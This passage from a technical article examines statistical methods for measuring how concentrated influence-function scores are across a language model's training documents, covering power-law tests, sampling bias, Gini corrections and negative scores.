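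The evidence is stronger for the 35-billion-parameter model. The difference is 0.04 for both correct and incorrect answers, with a p-value below 0.05 for the correct ones. Sampling error also can't easily explain this model's steepest slope, −0.45, which is about four standard errors from −0.36. The top document for that question was about a lunar eclipse, so the unusual slope may reflect an error in the influence scores.

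Even if the difference for the larger model is real, it is small in practice. In a pure Pareto distribution, a slope of −0.36 would put 5.2 percent of the influence in the top 1 percent of documents, and a slope of −0.32 would put 4.4 percent there. The top of the ranking therefore seems to have nearly the same shape for both kinds of question.

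## Testing whether the power law is justified

The methods for estimating α return a number for any list of positive scores, even if the scores don't follow a power law. A researcher therefore needs separate evidence that the tail follows one. Published claims of power laws often lack this evidence, and the errors are known well enough that researchers can check for them.

### A straight line on log-log axes

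If scores follow a power law, a plot of log score against log rank is a straight line, but many other distributions look almost straight over the range of a real data set. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, an exponential distribution and a lognormal distribution, and all three samples looked roughly straight. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm is normally distributed, which tends to happen when many independent factors multiply.

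A lognormal tail bends, but slowly. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores' natural logarithms, each tenfold increase in the score raises the local exponent by 2.3/σ², or about 0.6 when σ is 2. The top 500 influence scores may span less than a factor of ten. With the slope of −0.36 that Ruis and colleagues found for reasoning questions, the highest score is about nine times the 500th.

Suppose that 5 million scores are lognormal with σ = 1.6. On a plot of log score against log rank, a straight line fitted to the top 500 would have a slope of about −0.36, the same as for a power law with α = 2.8. The true slope would change from −0.40 at the 500th document to −0.30 at the first, but random variation among the highest scores would easily hide this slight bend.

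### Regression on a log-log plot

Researchers often support a straight-line fit by reporting R², the fraction of variance the line explains. In the lognormal example, R² would be above 0.99 if every score were at its expected position. It would also be above 0.99 for the top 500 of 5 million exponential scores, whose distribution is very different from a power law. Clauset and colleagues note that a low R² would be a good reason to reject a power law, but that R² is rarely low, whatever the true distribution.

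Regression can also give the wrong exponent. Goldstein, Morris and Yen (2004), in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, generated 50 samples of 10,000 values each from a power law with a density exponent of 2.5 and tried to recover the exponent. Clauset and colleagues ran a similar test on one sample of whole numbers and one of continuous values. The table gives the estimates.

| Method | Goldstein and colleagues | Clauset and colleagues, whole numbers | Clauset and colleagues, continuous values |
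|---|---|---|---|
| Line through a histogram with equal bins | 1.59 | 1.5 | 1.39 |
| Line through a histogram with widening bins | 1.78 | 1.5 | 1.19 |
| Line through the histogram's first five points | 2.50 | – | – |
| Line through the ranked values | – | 2.57 | 2.487 |
| Maximum likelihood | 2.50 | 2.49 | 2.50 |

Goldstein and colleagues' two fits to the full histogram underestimated the exponent by 36 and 29 percent. In the far tail, most bins are empty and nearly all the others hold a single value. Empty bins drop out of the fit because zero has no logarithm, while the bins with one value lie above the true curve and flatten the fitted line. Fitting only the first five points avoided the bias, but the estimates varied more than twice as much as maximum likelihood estimates.

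Fitting a line to the ranked values, as Ruis and colleagues did, does much better. Its main fault is that it treats the ranked points as independent, which makes the standard error too small. For the continuous sample, the software gave a standard error of 0.0003, but the estimate missed the true value by more than 40 times that. Gabaix and Ibragimov's formula gives a standard error of about 0.02, so the estimate itself was reasonable.

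Maximum likelihood avoids these problems if researchers apply it to the scores rather than the ranks. Corral, Serra and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2019), in *The distinct flavors of Zipf's law*, drew a million items from a true power law and fitted the result both ways. Their test rejected the power law at every cutoff when they treated an item's rank as the random quantity, but the power law passed when they used the number of times each item appeared, which corresponds to a document's score. An item's rank depends on everything else in the sample, and sorting forces the values to fall as rank rises. In preliminary results, Corral and colleagues found that fitting a limited range of ranks could instead make the power law look too plausible.

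### Simulating from the fitted law

Clauset and colleagues test a power law by asking whether it would often produce data that fit as badly as the real data. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a cutoff for the real scores, estimate α and calculate the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the scores and the fitted law.
2. Generate an artificial list of the same length. If k of the n real scores are in the tail, each artificial score has a probability of k/n of coming from the fitted power law. Otherwise, it is a random choice from the real scores below the cutoff. To draw a value from the power law, take a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculate x_min × u^(−1/α).
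3. Choose a new cutoff and estimate a new α for the artificial list, then calculate its distance from its own fitted law.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times. The p-value is the fraction of artificial lists whose distance is larger than that of the real list.

About 2,500 artificial lists give a p-value accurate to within 0.01. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or lower. A higher p-value shows only that the data are compatible with a power law.

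The power law has to be refitted to each artificial list because it was also fitted to the real scores, which reduced their distance from it. Without refitting, the artificial lists' distances will be too large, and a poor fit will look acceptable. For 500 whole-number values, Goldstein and colleagues calculated that a distance above 0.026 should count as a rejection at the 10 percent level. The threshold in the ordinary Kolmogorov-Smirnov table, which assumes that the exponent was known in advance, is about 0.055. Part of that gap arises because their data are whole numbers, but the ordinary threshold is too high for continuous data as well.

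### Fixed cutoffs and short tails

Grosse and colleagues fix the cutoff at the 500th score, as do Ruis and colleagues. A test with that cutoff may reject a power law that holds only for the top 200 scores. If the law extends to the top 5,000, the test leaves out nine-tenths of the scores that follow it. A rejection at a fixed cutoff therefore applies only to the scores above that cutoff.

Clauset and colleagues avoid this by choosing the cutoff from the data. Corral and colleagues instead try 20 cutoffs for every factor of ten and take the lowest one at which the p-value exceeds 0.2. Some distributions have no exact cutoff for either rule to find. A density proportional to (x + c)^(−a), for instance, approaches a power law as x grows but never becomes one. In such cases, Clauset and colleagues found that their estimates still approached the right exponent as the samples grew. For networks,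 *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* (2026) reports a bias that remains after the cutoff is selected automatically.

A higher cutoff also leaves fewer scores in the tail, and a small sample can pass almost any test. In simulations by Clauset and colleagues, samples of 100 or fewer values from lognormal and exponential distributions had average p-values above 0.1, so the test usually could not tell them from a power law. Among their 24 real data sets, which range from word counts to earthquakes, all six with fewer than 200 values in the tail passed, while four of the five with more than 5,000 failed. Small deviations from a power law are probably common, and only the large data sets contain enough values to reveal them.

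The ten made-up scores show that passing the test can be weak evidence for a power law. The five scores above the cutoff of 5 have a distance of 0.19 from the fitted power law. If the cutoff stays at 5, one in ten samples from a true power law would have a distance above about 0.40, so the power law passes easily. But an exponential distribution fitted to the same five scores has a distance of 0.25, so it also passes under the same threshold.

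### Comparing the power law with its rivals

A likelihood-ratio test compares two distributions directly. The researcher fits both to the scores above the same cutoff, calculates the logarithm of the probability density that each assigns to every score, and adds up the differences:

R = Σ [ln f_power(xᵢ) − ln f_rival(xᵢ)]

A positive R favours the power law and a negative R favours the rival, but either could arise by chance. The standard deviation of R is the standard deviation of the individual differences multiplied by the square root of the number of scores. R should be much further from zero than this standard deviation before it counts as evidence.

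For the five made-up scores above 5, comparing the power law with the exponential distribution gives R = −0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.99. The exponential fits slightly better, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 74 percent of the time (p = 0.74), so the test can't distinguish between the two. Unlike in the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a low p-value here means that the result is informative.

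The test needs modifying when one distribution is a special case of the other, because the more general one can never fit worse. For example, a pure power law is a special case of a power law with an exponential cutoff, which follows a power law up to a point and then falls off faster. Clauset and colleagues clearly preferred the form with a cutoff for almost half of their data sets.

"Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data" ruled out the exponential distribution for all but three of its 24 data sets, but it ruled out the lognormal for only one, and the power law also failed for that one. Even for its most convincing power law, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*, the comparison with the lognormal was inconclusive (p = 0.69). Fitting better than an exponential is therefore weak support for a power law, and a study that omits the lognormal hasn't tested the alternative that is hardest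 to rule out.

A tail of 500 influence scores would probably be too small to distinguish a power law from a lognormal. In the lognormal list with σ = 1.6, the true distribution's log-likelihood would exceed the fitted power law's by well under 1 unit on average, with a standard deviation of about 1. Distinguishing the two reliably would take several thousand scores in the tail.

### Scores that depend on each other

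All these tests assume that the scores are independent. In *Testing statistical laws in complex systems*, Gerlach and Altmann (2019) generated sequences that followed a power law in the long run but in which each value depended on the one before. The standard test wrongly rejected the power law in nearly every large sample. Dependent values contain less information than the same number of independent ones, so they deviate further from the fitted law than the test's independent artificial samples do.

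In this example, two values had to be 407 steps apart before they were effectively independent, so a sequence of 100,000 values was equivalent to only about 245 independent ones. Gerlach and Altmann propose shuffling the data, keeping a random subset of about the effective size and then running the standard test. This brought the rate of false rejections down to the expected 5 percent. On four real data sets, including earthquake magnitudes and the word frequencies in *Ulysses*, the standard test rejected the proposed law every time, while the corrected test rejected it only once.

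Near-duplicate pages and neighbouring passages from one book tend to have similar influence scores, so the scores are not all independent. If the top 500 consisted of 100 groups of five near-copies, the tail would carry about as much information as 100 independent scores, and the standard error of α would be about 2.2 (√5) times what the usual formula gives. A simple remedy is to keep one document from each group before fitting. A researcher who can't identify the groups can repeat the test on random subsets of different sizes, as Gerlach and Altmann suggest, and report the size at which the test starts to reject the power law.

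### The tests behind the published power laws

Grosse and colleagues did more testing than Ruis and colleagues. They compared several distributions and ran Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on eight queries for their 52-billion-parameter model. The names below are their query labels.

| Query | p-value |
|---|---|
| shutdown | 0.92 |
| bullet | 0.69 |
| paperclips_large | 0.60 |
| rot23 | 0.58 |
| paperclips | 0.43 |
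| superintelligent | 0.10 |
| objective | 0.01 |
| water | 0.01 |

They count two rejections and conclude that the power law is a reasonable fit for most queries. But they quote the rule that a p-value of 0.1 or below rules it out, which would make three rejections. The third would be "superintelligent", whose unrounded p-value may have been just above 0.1. Clauset and colleagues don't apply the cutoff strictly either, since they count a data set with a p-value of 0.10 as passing.

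A more important question is whether Grosse and colleagues refitted the power law to each artificial sample. They describe measuring each sample's distance from the fitted law but don't mention refitting. If they did not refit, all eight p-values are too high. For 500 scores and a fixed cutoff, a p-value of 0.28 without refitting corresponds to about 0.10 with it, and 0.10 corresponds to about 0.02. The test would then clearly reject the power law for "superintelligent". The other five queries would still pass, because their p-values are all above 0.28.

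The rejections are unlikely to be due to chance. If all eight tails followed power laws and the tests were independent, two or more p-values of about 0.01 would occur less than 1 percent of the time. But clusters of similar documents, or a cutoff that was too low for those queries, could also have caused the rejections.

The result for "water" matters because it is one of the three queries for which Grosse and colleagues say the standard deviation is infinite, and its exponent of 2.57 comes from a fit that their own test rejects. The other two, "paperclips_large" and "shutdown", pass the test comfortably. Even for these, the claim of an infinite standard deviation concerns scores far beyond any they observed. A lognormal distribution has a finite standard deviation however large σ is, and 500 scores may not be enough to rule one out.

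The power law fitted best for most queries when compared with the exponential, Weibull, exponential Weibull, Rayleigh, Gumbel and generalised extreme value distributions. Although the comparison omits the lognormal, it is otherwise fairly demanding, since the Weibull family includes the stretched exponential, another common alternative. But fitting best does not show that the power law's advantage is larger than chance would produce.

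Ruis and colleagues judged the power law by how straight the plots looked. They describe no goodness-of-fit test and no comparison with other distributions. Their slopes still describe how quickly scores fall over the first 500 ranks, apart from estimation errors in the scores. Comparing reasoning with factual questions does not require an exact power law, because every slope covers the same ranks. An exact power law is needed to convert a slope into a tail exponent or to use it to predict the scores of unseen documents.

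### How strict the tests should be

The same argument has gone on for years in network science, where researchers claimed that most real networks are "scale-free", meaning that the number of connections per node follows a power law. Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, applied strict tests to 927 network data sets. Only 4 percent showed the strongest grade of evidence for a power law, and 52 percent showed the weakest.

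Their grades show how much depends on the definition. Many of the data sets contained several networks, and one of the lower grades requires only that the test can't reject a power law for at least half of them. The next grade also requires at least 50 nodes in the tail. For the two highest grades, the density exponent must also lie between 2 and 3, and no rival, including the lognormal, may fit significantly better in most of the networks. If each query counted as a network, the results of Grosse and colleagues would meet the p-value and tail-size requirements, but they could not qualify for the highest grades without a comparison with the lognormal.

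Gerlach and Altmann object that such tests reject the power law too readily. The tests check the power law and the independence of the data together, so a rejection may mean only that the data are dependent. They mention Broido and Clauset's study and Stumpf and Porter's *Critical Truths About Power Laws* (2012) among the claims that dependence puts in doubt. But the power law for connections on the Internet failed even after Gerlach and Altmann allowed for dependence.

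*Scale-free Networks Well Done* (2018) objects to the definition instead. It counts a distribution as a power law if the fraction of values above x is

ℓ(x) × x^(−α)

where ℓ(x) varies so slowly that, for very large x, doubling x hardly changes it. Two distributions can then have the same α but very different shapes at ordinary values. The paper argues that α alone determines several important properties of very large networks, so insisting on an exact power law above some cutoff misses the point. It concedes that some properties of finite networks do depend on ℓ(x). The lognormal does not qualify even under this looser definition, because its local exponent never settles down. But no finite list of scores can show whether an exponent would eventually settle.

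For influence scores, the right standard depends on how far a claim extrapolates beyond the data. Suppose the researcher with 5 million scores wants to find 500 documents that score at least ten times the present cutoff. The researcher would need to score about 600 times as many documents under a power law with a slope of −0.36, and about 800 times as many under the lognormal with σ = 1.6. These estimates are similar because the highest score already observed is close to ten times the cutoff. For documents at 100 times the cutoff, the estimates diverge to about 360,000 times as many under the power law and 4.8 million times as many under the lognormal.

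Grosse and colleagues estimated that, for most queries, scanning about 5 million unfiltered sequences would match the best results of a keyword-based search. They had already scanned roughly that many, so the estimate barely extrapolates. It would probably hold if a different distribution replaced the power law, but their statement about infinite standard deviations would not.

### What a good fit leaves out

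Even a perfect fit to the top 500 of 5 million scores describes only 0.01 percent of the list, so it can't determine any statistic that uses the whole list. The table below compares 5 million positive scores that follow a pure Pareto distribution with 5 million that follow the lognormal. The top 500 scores in the two lists would be almost impossible to tell apart.

| Statistic | Pareto, α = 2.8 | Lognormal, σ = 1.6 |
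|---|---|---|
| Slope fitted to the top 500 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Share of the top 500 | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Share of the top 1% | 5% | 23% |
| Share of the top 5% | 15% | 48% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Effective number of documents (order 2) | 3.4 million | 390,000 |

The first list is fairly even by the Gini coefficient, and the second is very uneven. Ruis and colleagues report that the top 5 percent of positively scored documents held about 20 percent of the positive influence, which matches neither list. The bulk of their scores must therefore be distributed some other way, which could not be inferred from the slope of the top 500. In both lists, the top 500 hold less than 2 percent of the influence, so even a steep tail would not show where the rest comes from.

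## Scoring only a sample of the corpus

Even a full list of scores usually covers only a small part of the corpus. Ruis and colleagues explain that ranking a model's whole pretraining set for a single query would take about as much computation as pretraining the model. They therefore sampled 5 million documents, including several from each training batch. The sample contains about 2.5 billion tokens, while current models train on trillions. At the same average length, 1 trillion tokens would make up about 2 billion documents. Sindlinger and colleagues also drew a sample, of 5 million sentences. Scoring everything is practical for small models. Dai and colleagues trained models with about 67 million parameters and scored all 2.4 million training sentences.

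Scoring only a sample changes which scores are in the list, and this affects every concentration statistic. Each document's score stays the same, because the model was still trained on the whole corpus. The results below assume a random sample, so they don't apply to documents preselected by a keyword search.

### What a random sample misses

Suppose a corpus contains 500 million documents and a researcher scores a random sample of 5 million, or 1 percent. On average, 99 of the unscored documents would score higher than every document in the sample, whatever the distribution of the scores.

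If ten documents held nearly all the influence on a query, a random 1 percent sample of the corpus would miss all ten about 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰ = 0.904). The sampled scores could then look diffuse, and no statistic calculated from them could reveal the concentration in the full corpus.

Ruis and colleagues found that the total influence of their sample varied more across factual questions than across reasoning questions. They infer that whether the sample includes the most influential documents depends more on chance for factual questions. This may have contributed to their surprising finding that influence was slightly less concentrated for factual questions than for reasoning questions.

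Sindlinger and colleagues avoid the problem for facts by adding every sentence relevant to a fact to a fixed base sample of 5 million. This lets them test whether attribution methods can find those sentences. But relevant sentences then make up a larger fraction of the scored sentences than of the corpus, so a top-k share computed from those scores would not describe the corpus.

Sampling also hides duplicates. If a text appears 100 times in the corpus, a 1 percent sample contains one copy on average, and the list doesn't show that there are others.

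### Top-k shares and Gini coefficients in longer lists

The share held by a fixed number of documents falls as the list grows. The top 500 of 5 million documents correspond to the top 50,000 of 500 million, so the top-500 share of the sample is a poor estimate of the top-500 share of the corpus. If the scores follow a power law with α above 1, the highest scores grow in proportion to n^(1/α) and the total grows in proportion to n, so the top-500 share falls roughly as n^(−(1 − 1/α)). Going from 5 million to 500 million documents would divide it by about 19 if α is 2.8, by 4.6 if α is 1.5 and by only 1.5 if α is 1.1.

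The share held by a fixed percentage, such as the top 1 percent, is easier to compare, but samples underestimate it on average when the tail is heavy. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, simulated samples from a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1, for which the top 1 percent should hold 65.8 percent of the total. Fontanari, Taleb and Cirillo (2017), in *Gini estimation under infinite variance*, did the same for the Gini coefficient, whose true value for this distribution is 0.833.

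| Number of scores | Average top-1% share | Average Gini |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.405 | 0.711 |
| 10,000 | 0.486 | 0.750 |
| 100,000 | 0.539 | 0.775 |
| 1 million | 0.581 | 0.790 |
| 10 million | 0.592 | 0.802 |
| 100 million | 0.607 | – |
| True value | 0.658 | 0.833 |

Single samples also vary a great deal. With a million scores, the top-1-percent share had a standard deviation of 0.085.

The bias arises because each further increase in a very high score raises the top group's share by less. Suppose the top group holds 50 of 100 units of influence. Adding a document with a score of 100 would raise its share to 150/200, or 75 percent, while a score of 200 would raise it to 250/300, or 83 percent. If the new score is equally likely to be 0 or 200, the average score is still 100, but the average share is only 67 percent. The share is a concave function of the new score, so uncertainty about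 that score lowers the average share. Taleb and Douady note that scores below the threshold have a weaker, opposite effect.

They conjecture from their simulations that the bias shrinks in proportion to n^(−(α − 1)). If so, halving the bias would take about 1,000 times as many documents when α is 1.1, but four times as many when α is 1.5. The bias is small when α is near 2.

The true values in the table are limits for an infinitely long list. In a corpus of 100 million documents with this distribution, the top 1 percent would hold 60.7 percent on average, below the limit of 65.8 percent. A sample of a million documents would therefore understate the corpus's share by about 2.6 percentage points on average.

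The bias would be smaller still if only the very top of the list followed a power law. Suppose the top 500 of 5 million scores follow one with α = 1.1 and hold 1 percent of the influence. In a corpus of 500 million, the top 50,000 documents would hold about 1.4 percent, because the longer list would include some rare, very high scores that the sample lacks. The top-1-percent share would rise by less than half a percentage point. The simulated biases are so large because the whole list follows the power law.

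### Averages over parts of a corpus

Splitting a large corpus into shards and averaging their top-k shares can understate the concentration of the whole corpus. The top 1 percent of each shard together make up 1 percent of the corpus, but not necessarily its highest-scoring 1 percent, so the corpus's actual top 1 percent hold at least as much influence. Taleb and Douady prove that the average share across shards, weighted by each shard's total influence, cannot exceed the share for the whole corpus.

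For example, the ten made-up scores could form one shard of 40, 20, 5, 3 and 2 and another of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. The top 20 percent of each shard is one document, which holds 57 percent of the influence in the first shard and 33 percent in the second. The weighted average is 50 percent, but the top two documents in the whole corpus hold 60 percent. The same reasoning applies at every percentage, and therefore to the Gini. The shards' Ginis are 0.531 and 0.267, and their weighted average is 0.452, while the Gini of the whole corpus is 0.516.

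The effective number of documents can be wrong in the other direction. At order 2, it is 2.40 for the first shard, 4.09 for the second and 4.43 for the whole corpus. Averaging the two shards' values would make influence look more concentrated than it is, because each shard contains fewer documents. Pooling the scores before calculating any statistic avoids both errors.

### Correcting the Gini coefficient

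The Gini's bias depends on the tail of the score distribution. De la Peña, Yao and Zou (2025) show in *A Scalable Formula for the Moments of a Family of Self-Normalized Statistics* that the normalised Gini is unbiased at any sample size if the scores follow a gamma distribution, a family that includes the exponential. For Pareto distributions, they find a downward bias that grows as α or the sample size falls.

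Fontanari and colleagues study the case where α is between 1 and 2, which makes the variance infinite. For large samples, the errors in the Gini follow a skewed distribution instead of a normal one. Most samples give a value that is too low, while a few that contain an enormous score give one that is too high. Because the Gini can't exceed 1, these overestimates are too small to offset the underestimates, so the average is also too low.

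One correction replaces the sample Gini with the formula for a Pareto distribution, 1/(2α − 1), using the maximum-likelihood estimate of α. In Fontanari and colleagues' simulations, its estimates averaged the correct value, 0.833, with only 1,000 scores. The other keeps the sample Gini and adds the distance between the peak and the mean of the skewed error distribution. It helped considerably in samples of up to 1,000, but Fontanari and colleagues advise caution because the correction must itself be estimated.

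De la Peña and colleagues calculate the expected bias directly and subtract it. They tested several estimators on samples of 20 and 50 Pareto values, and the uncorrected Gini always had the largest bias. Subtracting the bias worked about as well as using the Pareto formula, provided that α was estimated by maximum likelihood.

All three corrections rely on a known type of distribution, which is a serious limitation for influence scores. The Pareto formula would be badly wrong if only the top 500 of 5 million scores followed a power law, because the Gini depends mostly on the other scores. A safer approach is to keep the actual scores below the cutoff and replace only those above it with a fitted tail. If α is above 1, the average score in that tail is

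x_min × α/(α − 1)

This average is very sensitive to α when α is close to 1. The five made-up scores above 5 average 16.8, but the fitted α of 1.04 implies an average of about 130. The estimate of 1.25, which also counts the score at the cutoff, implies about 25. Five scores are too few for this correction.

### How the effective number grows

The effective number of order 2 is (Σ sᵢ)²/Σ sᵢ², so its growth depends on how quickly the two sums grow. In a list of n scores with a power-law tail, the highest score is roughly proportional to n^(1/α), because about one score is expected to exceed that level.

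If α is above 2, the scores have a finite mean and variance, so the sum of the scores and the sum of their squares both grow in proportion to n. The effective number is then proportional to n²/n = n. If α is between 1 and 2, the sum of the scores still grows in proportion to n, but the few largest scores dominate the sum of squares, which grows as n^(2/α). If α is below 1, the few largest scores dominate both sums.

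| Tail exponent | Sum of scores | Sum of squared scores | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| α above 2 | n | n | n |
| α between 1 and 2 | n | n^(2/α) | n^(2 − 2/α) |
| α below 1 | n^(1/α) | n^(2/α) | Stays bounded |

*Asymptotic analysis for the ratio of the random sum of squares* (Ladoucette and Teugels, 2005) proves these rates for the sum of squared shares, which is the reciprocal of the effective number. *Domains of attraction of the random vector (X,X^2) and applications* (2007) derives equivalent rates for the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. If D is the effective number, the coefficient of variation is √(n/D − 1).

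When α is below 2, the effective number remains random no matter how long the list is. Two samples of 5 million documents from the same corpus could have quite different effective numbers, because each number depends on the few highest scores that happened to be in its sample.

The sum of squared shares averaged over many samples also behaves differently from its value in a typical sample. *Asymptotic results on the moments of the ratio of the random sum* (Ladoucette, 2005) shows that for α between 1 and 2, the average falls as n^(1 − α), more slowly than the typical value. Rare samples in which one document holds much of the influence keep the average high. If α is 1.5, scoring 100 times as many documents makes the typical value about 22 times smaller but the average only 10 times smaller. If α is below 1, the average approaches 1 − α. For α = 0.5 this is one half, the value for two equally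 influential documents, no matter how many documents the researcher scores.

### From 5 million to 500 million documents

If a sample of 5 million documents has an effective number of 10,000, the table's extrapolation to a corpus of 500 million is 10,000 multiplied by 100^(2 − 2/α), or by 100 if α is above 2.

| α | Growth factor | Effective number for the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
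| 1.1 | 2.3 | 23,000 |
| 1.28 | 7.5 | 75,000 |
| 1.5 | 22 | 215,000 |
| 1.57 | 28 | 283,000 |
| Above 2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The values 1.1, 1.28 and 1.57 come from treating the three exponents that Grosse and colleagues reported as exponents of the density. If they are exponents of the survival function instead, the growth factor is 100 for all three, and the extrapolated effective number for the paperclip query would be a million rather than 23,000.

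Sampling error in α also makes the growth factor uncertain. If α is estimated at 1.1 from 500 scores, two standard errors on either side give a range from 1.0 to 1.2, which corresponds to growth factors from 1 to 4.6.

These factors are limits for very long lists, and the growth approaches them slowly when α is close to 1 or 2. If the corpus grew from 5 million to 500 million documents, a pure Pareto distribution would give a factor of roughly 2.8 instead of 2.3 for α = 1.1, and roughly 85 instead of 100 for α = 2.1.

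A larger error can arise if the power law holds only at the top and the other scores contribute most of the sum of squares. Let t be the fraction of the sum of squares that comes from scores in the power-law tail. If α is between 1 and 2, the growth factor is then approximately

10,000 / (100(1 − t) + t × 100^(2/α))

For α = 1.1, the factor is 2.3 if the whole sum comes from the tail but about 19 if only a tenth does. A researcher can calculate t from the list instead of assuming it is 1.

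Simulation accounts for these complications together. The researcher generates an artificial corpus of 500 million scores, using the same method as for the artificial lists in Clauset and colleagues' test, and calculates all the statistics. Repeating this with different values of α shows how much each statistic depends on the tail. The simulation still assumes that the power law continues beyond the highest observed score.

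### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

An ordinary bootstrap resamples the observed scores, so no resample can contain a score higher than the observed maximum. A fresh sample of the same size from the corpus would contain one about half the time.

The new lists also vary in how many copies of the top document they contain. About 37 percent have none, 37 percent have one and 18 percent have two. Suppose the top document holds 10 percent of the influence and no other document holds more than a tiny share. The effective number is then far higher than 100 if a new list omits the top document, close to 100 if it contains one copy and about 60 if it contains two. The resulting interval mostly reflects how many times the bootstrap drew that document.

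With a light tail, the problem disappears as the list grows, because the top document matters less and less. For the Gini and percentage shares, it persists if α is below 2. The order-2 effective number needs a lighter tail because it squares the scores. Ladoucette and Teugels find that its reciprocal has non-normal errors for α below 4, so the usual intervals can be unreliable even when the variance is finite. The slopes of Ruis and colleagues imply exponents of about 2.8, which fall in this range. With 5 million scores and α = 2.8, however, the errors would be only about 1 percent, so the shape of their distribution would hardly matter.

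The bootstrap that Clauset and colleagues recommend for α itself doesn't have this problem, because the Hill estimator uses the logarithms of the scores, which have finite variance for any power law.

One alternative is subsampling, in which the researcher draws many smaller lists from the 5 million scores, each with, for example, 50,000 scores drawn without repeats, and calculates the statistic for each list. The top document appears in only 1 percent of these lists, much as a very rare score would appear in only a few fresh samples. The variation between the lists shows the uncertainty for 50,000 scores, which the researcher scales down to estimate the uncertainty for 5 million.

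The usual rule would divide the variation by 10, the square root of 100. For the Gini with α between 1 and 2, the results of Fontanari and colleagues imply dividing by 100^(1 − 1/α), which is 4.6 if α is 1.5 and 1.5 if α is 1.1. Comparing the variation at two subsample sizes helps check this rate. If the average value of the statistic is still rising as the list grows, that would be a sign of bias.

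The other option is to estimate α first and calculate the statistic from the fitted tail, as Taleb and Douady recommend for top-k shares. The uncertainty in α carries over to the result. For a pure Pareto distribution with α estimated at 1.1 and a standard error of 0.05, varying α by two standard errors in either direction gives a top-1-percent share anywhere from 46 to 100 percent.

Taleb and Douady suggest using a value of α near the lower end of its range. Lowering α raises concentration by more than an equal increase reduces it, so using the average α underestimates the expected share. If α is equally likely to be 1.05 or 1.15, the expected share is 67.6 percent, compared with 65.8 percent for α = 1.1. Correcting for this adds only 1.8 percentage points, and using the lower end would add much more. That may suit a risk manager who wants to avoid underestimating extreme losses, but a study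 of whether influence comes from few or many documents should report the whole range.

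## Positive and negative influence in the same list

Suppose the made-up corpus gains ten documents that make the completion less likely, with scores of

−18, −15, −12, −10, −9, −8, −7, −5, −4 and −2.

The positive scores still add up to 100, but the negative ones add up to −90, so the net total is 10. When scores are divided by this total, the top document holds 400 percent of the influence, and the ten positive documents together hold 1,000 percent. The Gini coefficient is 13.4, although it should never exceed 1. The effective number of documents is 0.03 at order 2 and 0.25 at order ∞. It is undefined at order 1 because the formula takes the logarithm of every share, and a negative share has no logarithm.

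### A total that can approach zero

These failures occur because each measure divides by the total score or the mean. If no score is negative, the total is at least as large as any single score, so no share can exceed 1. When positive and negative scores offset each other, the total can be much smaller than individual scores. The top document's share here is 40/10, or 4. The Gini divides the average difference between two randomly drawn scores, here 13.41, by twice the mean, and the mean is only 0.5. The sum of squared shares can't exceed 1 for non-negative scores, but here it is 32.9, so its reciprocal is only 0.03.

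The shares are also unstable. One more document with a score of −9 would reduce the net to 1 and raise the top document's share to 4,000 percent. If the new document scored −10, the net would be zero and the shares would be undefined. If it scored −11, the net would be −1 and the top document's share would be −4,000 percent, even though that document does the most to raise the completion's probability.

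Influence function scores should have a net total near zero. The method assumes that the model is at an optimum, where the gradients of all the training documents sum to zero. Each score is a linear function of its document's gradient, so the scores over the whole training set must also sum to zero. Intuitively, adding one more copy of every document doesn't change the average training loss, so the optimal parameters and the model's outputs don't change either.

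Language models stop training before they reach an optimum, so the sum isn't exactly zero. But this nonzero sum estimates how the output would change if the model fitted its whole corpus a little better, not how much the corpus has contributed to the output so far.

### Other totals

A researcher can avoid a vanishing denominator by using only the scores of one sign or by taking absolute values, but these choices measure different things.

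| Scores used | Question | Largest share | Effective number (order 2) | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive only | How many documents support the completion? | 40% | 4.43 | 0.516 |
| Negative only | How many documents count against it? | 20% | 7.85 | 0.296 |
| Absolute values | How many documents affect it in either direction? | 21% | 10.97 | 0.428 |
| Squares | How many documents explain the differences between models trained on random parts of the corpus? | 49% | 3.69 | 0.725 |

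The positive scores are useful to a developer who wants to remove a behaviour by deleting the documents that support it, and the negative scores to someone who wants to find the documents that suppress it, perhaps to add more. In the made-up corpus, support for the completion is more concentrated than opposition to it. A study should also report the two totals, which are 100 and 90 here.

Ruis and colleagues ranked and totalled positive and negative influence scores separately. They found similar differences between factual and reasoning questions in both sets.

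Absolute values combine positive and negative influence, which can hide a large difference in how concentrated each one is. Suppose 100 documents each have a score of 1 and one document has a score of −100. Support for the completion is spread equally over 100 documents, and all the negative influence comes from one. The effective number for the absolute values is only about 4, which makes it look as if very few documents matter. Dagli and colleagues compute their Gini coefficients and top-10-percent shares from absolute values, so these measures describe influence in both directions together.

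Squared scores are relevant to the narrower question of how much each document would make the completion's log-probability vary between models trained on random halves of the corpus. If the documents' effects were additive, each document would contribute to the variance in proportion to its squared score. The top document would account for 49 percent of the variance, although it holds only 21 percent of the absolute influence. For other purposes, squaring gives the largest scores too much weight.

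Another approach is to shift the scores until none is negative. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measure how far each training example moves a model towards its final parameters. To compare easy and difficult texts, they rescale the scores in each stage of training so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then divide the examples into five equal groups by how hard the text is for a model to predict. In the middle of training, the hardest group's share rises from about 20 to 25 percent, and the easiest group's falls from about 20 to 15 percent.

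This works for ranking groups of equal size, but the shares themselves depend on the lowest score. In the made-up list, the rescaling adds 18 to every score before dividing by 58, so a document with no influence would get about 5 percent of the total. The top document's share falls to 16 percent. If the lowest score were −100 instead of −18, the top document's share would be 7 percent, even with the same original score. Shares of rescaled scores are therefore not comparable with ordinary top-k shares.

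### Signs and larger units

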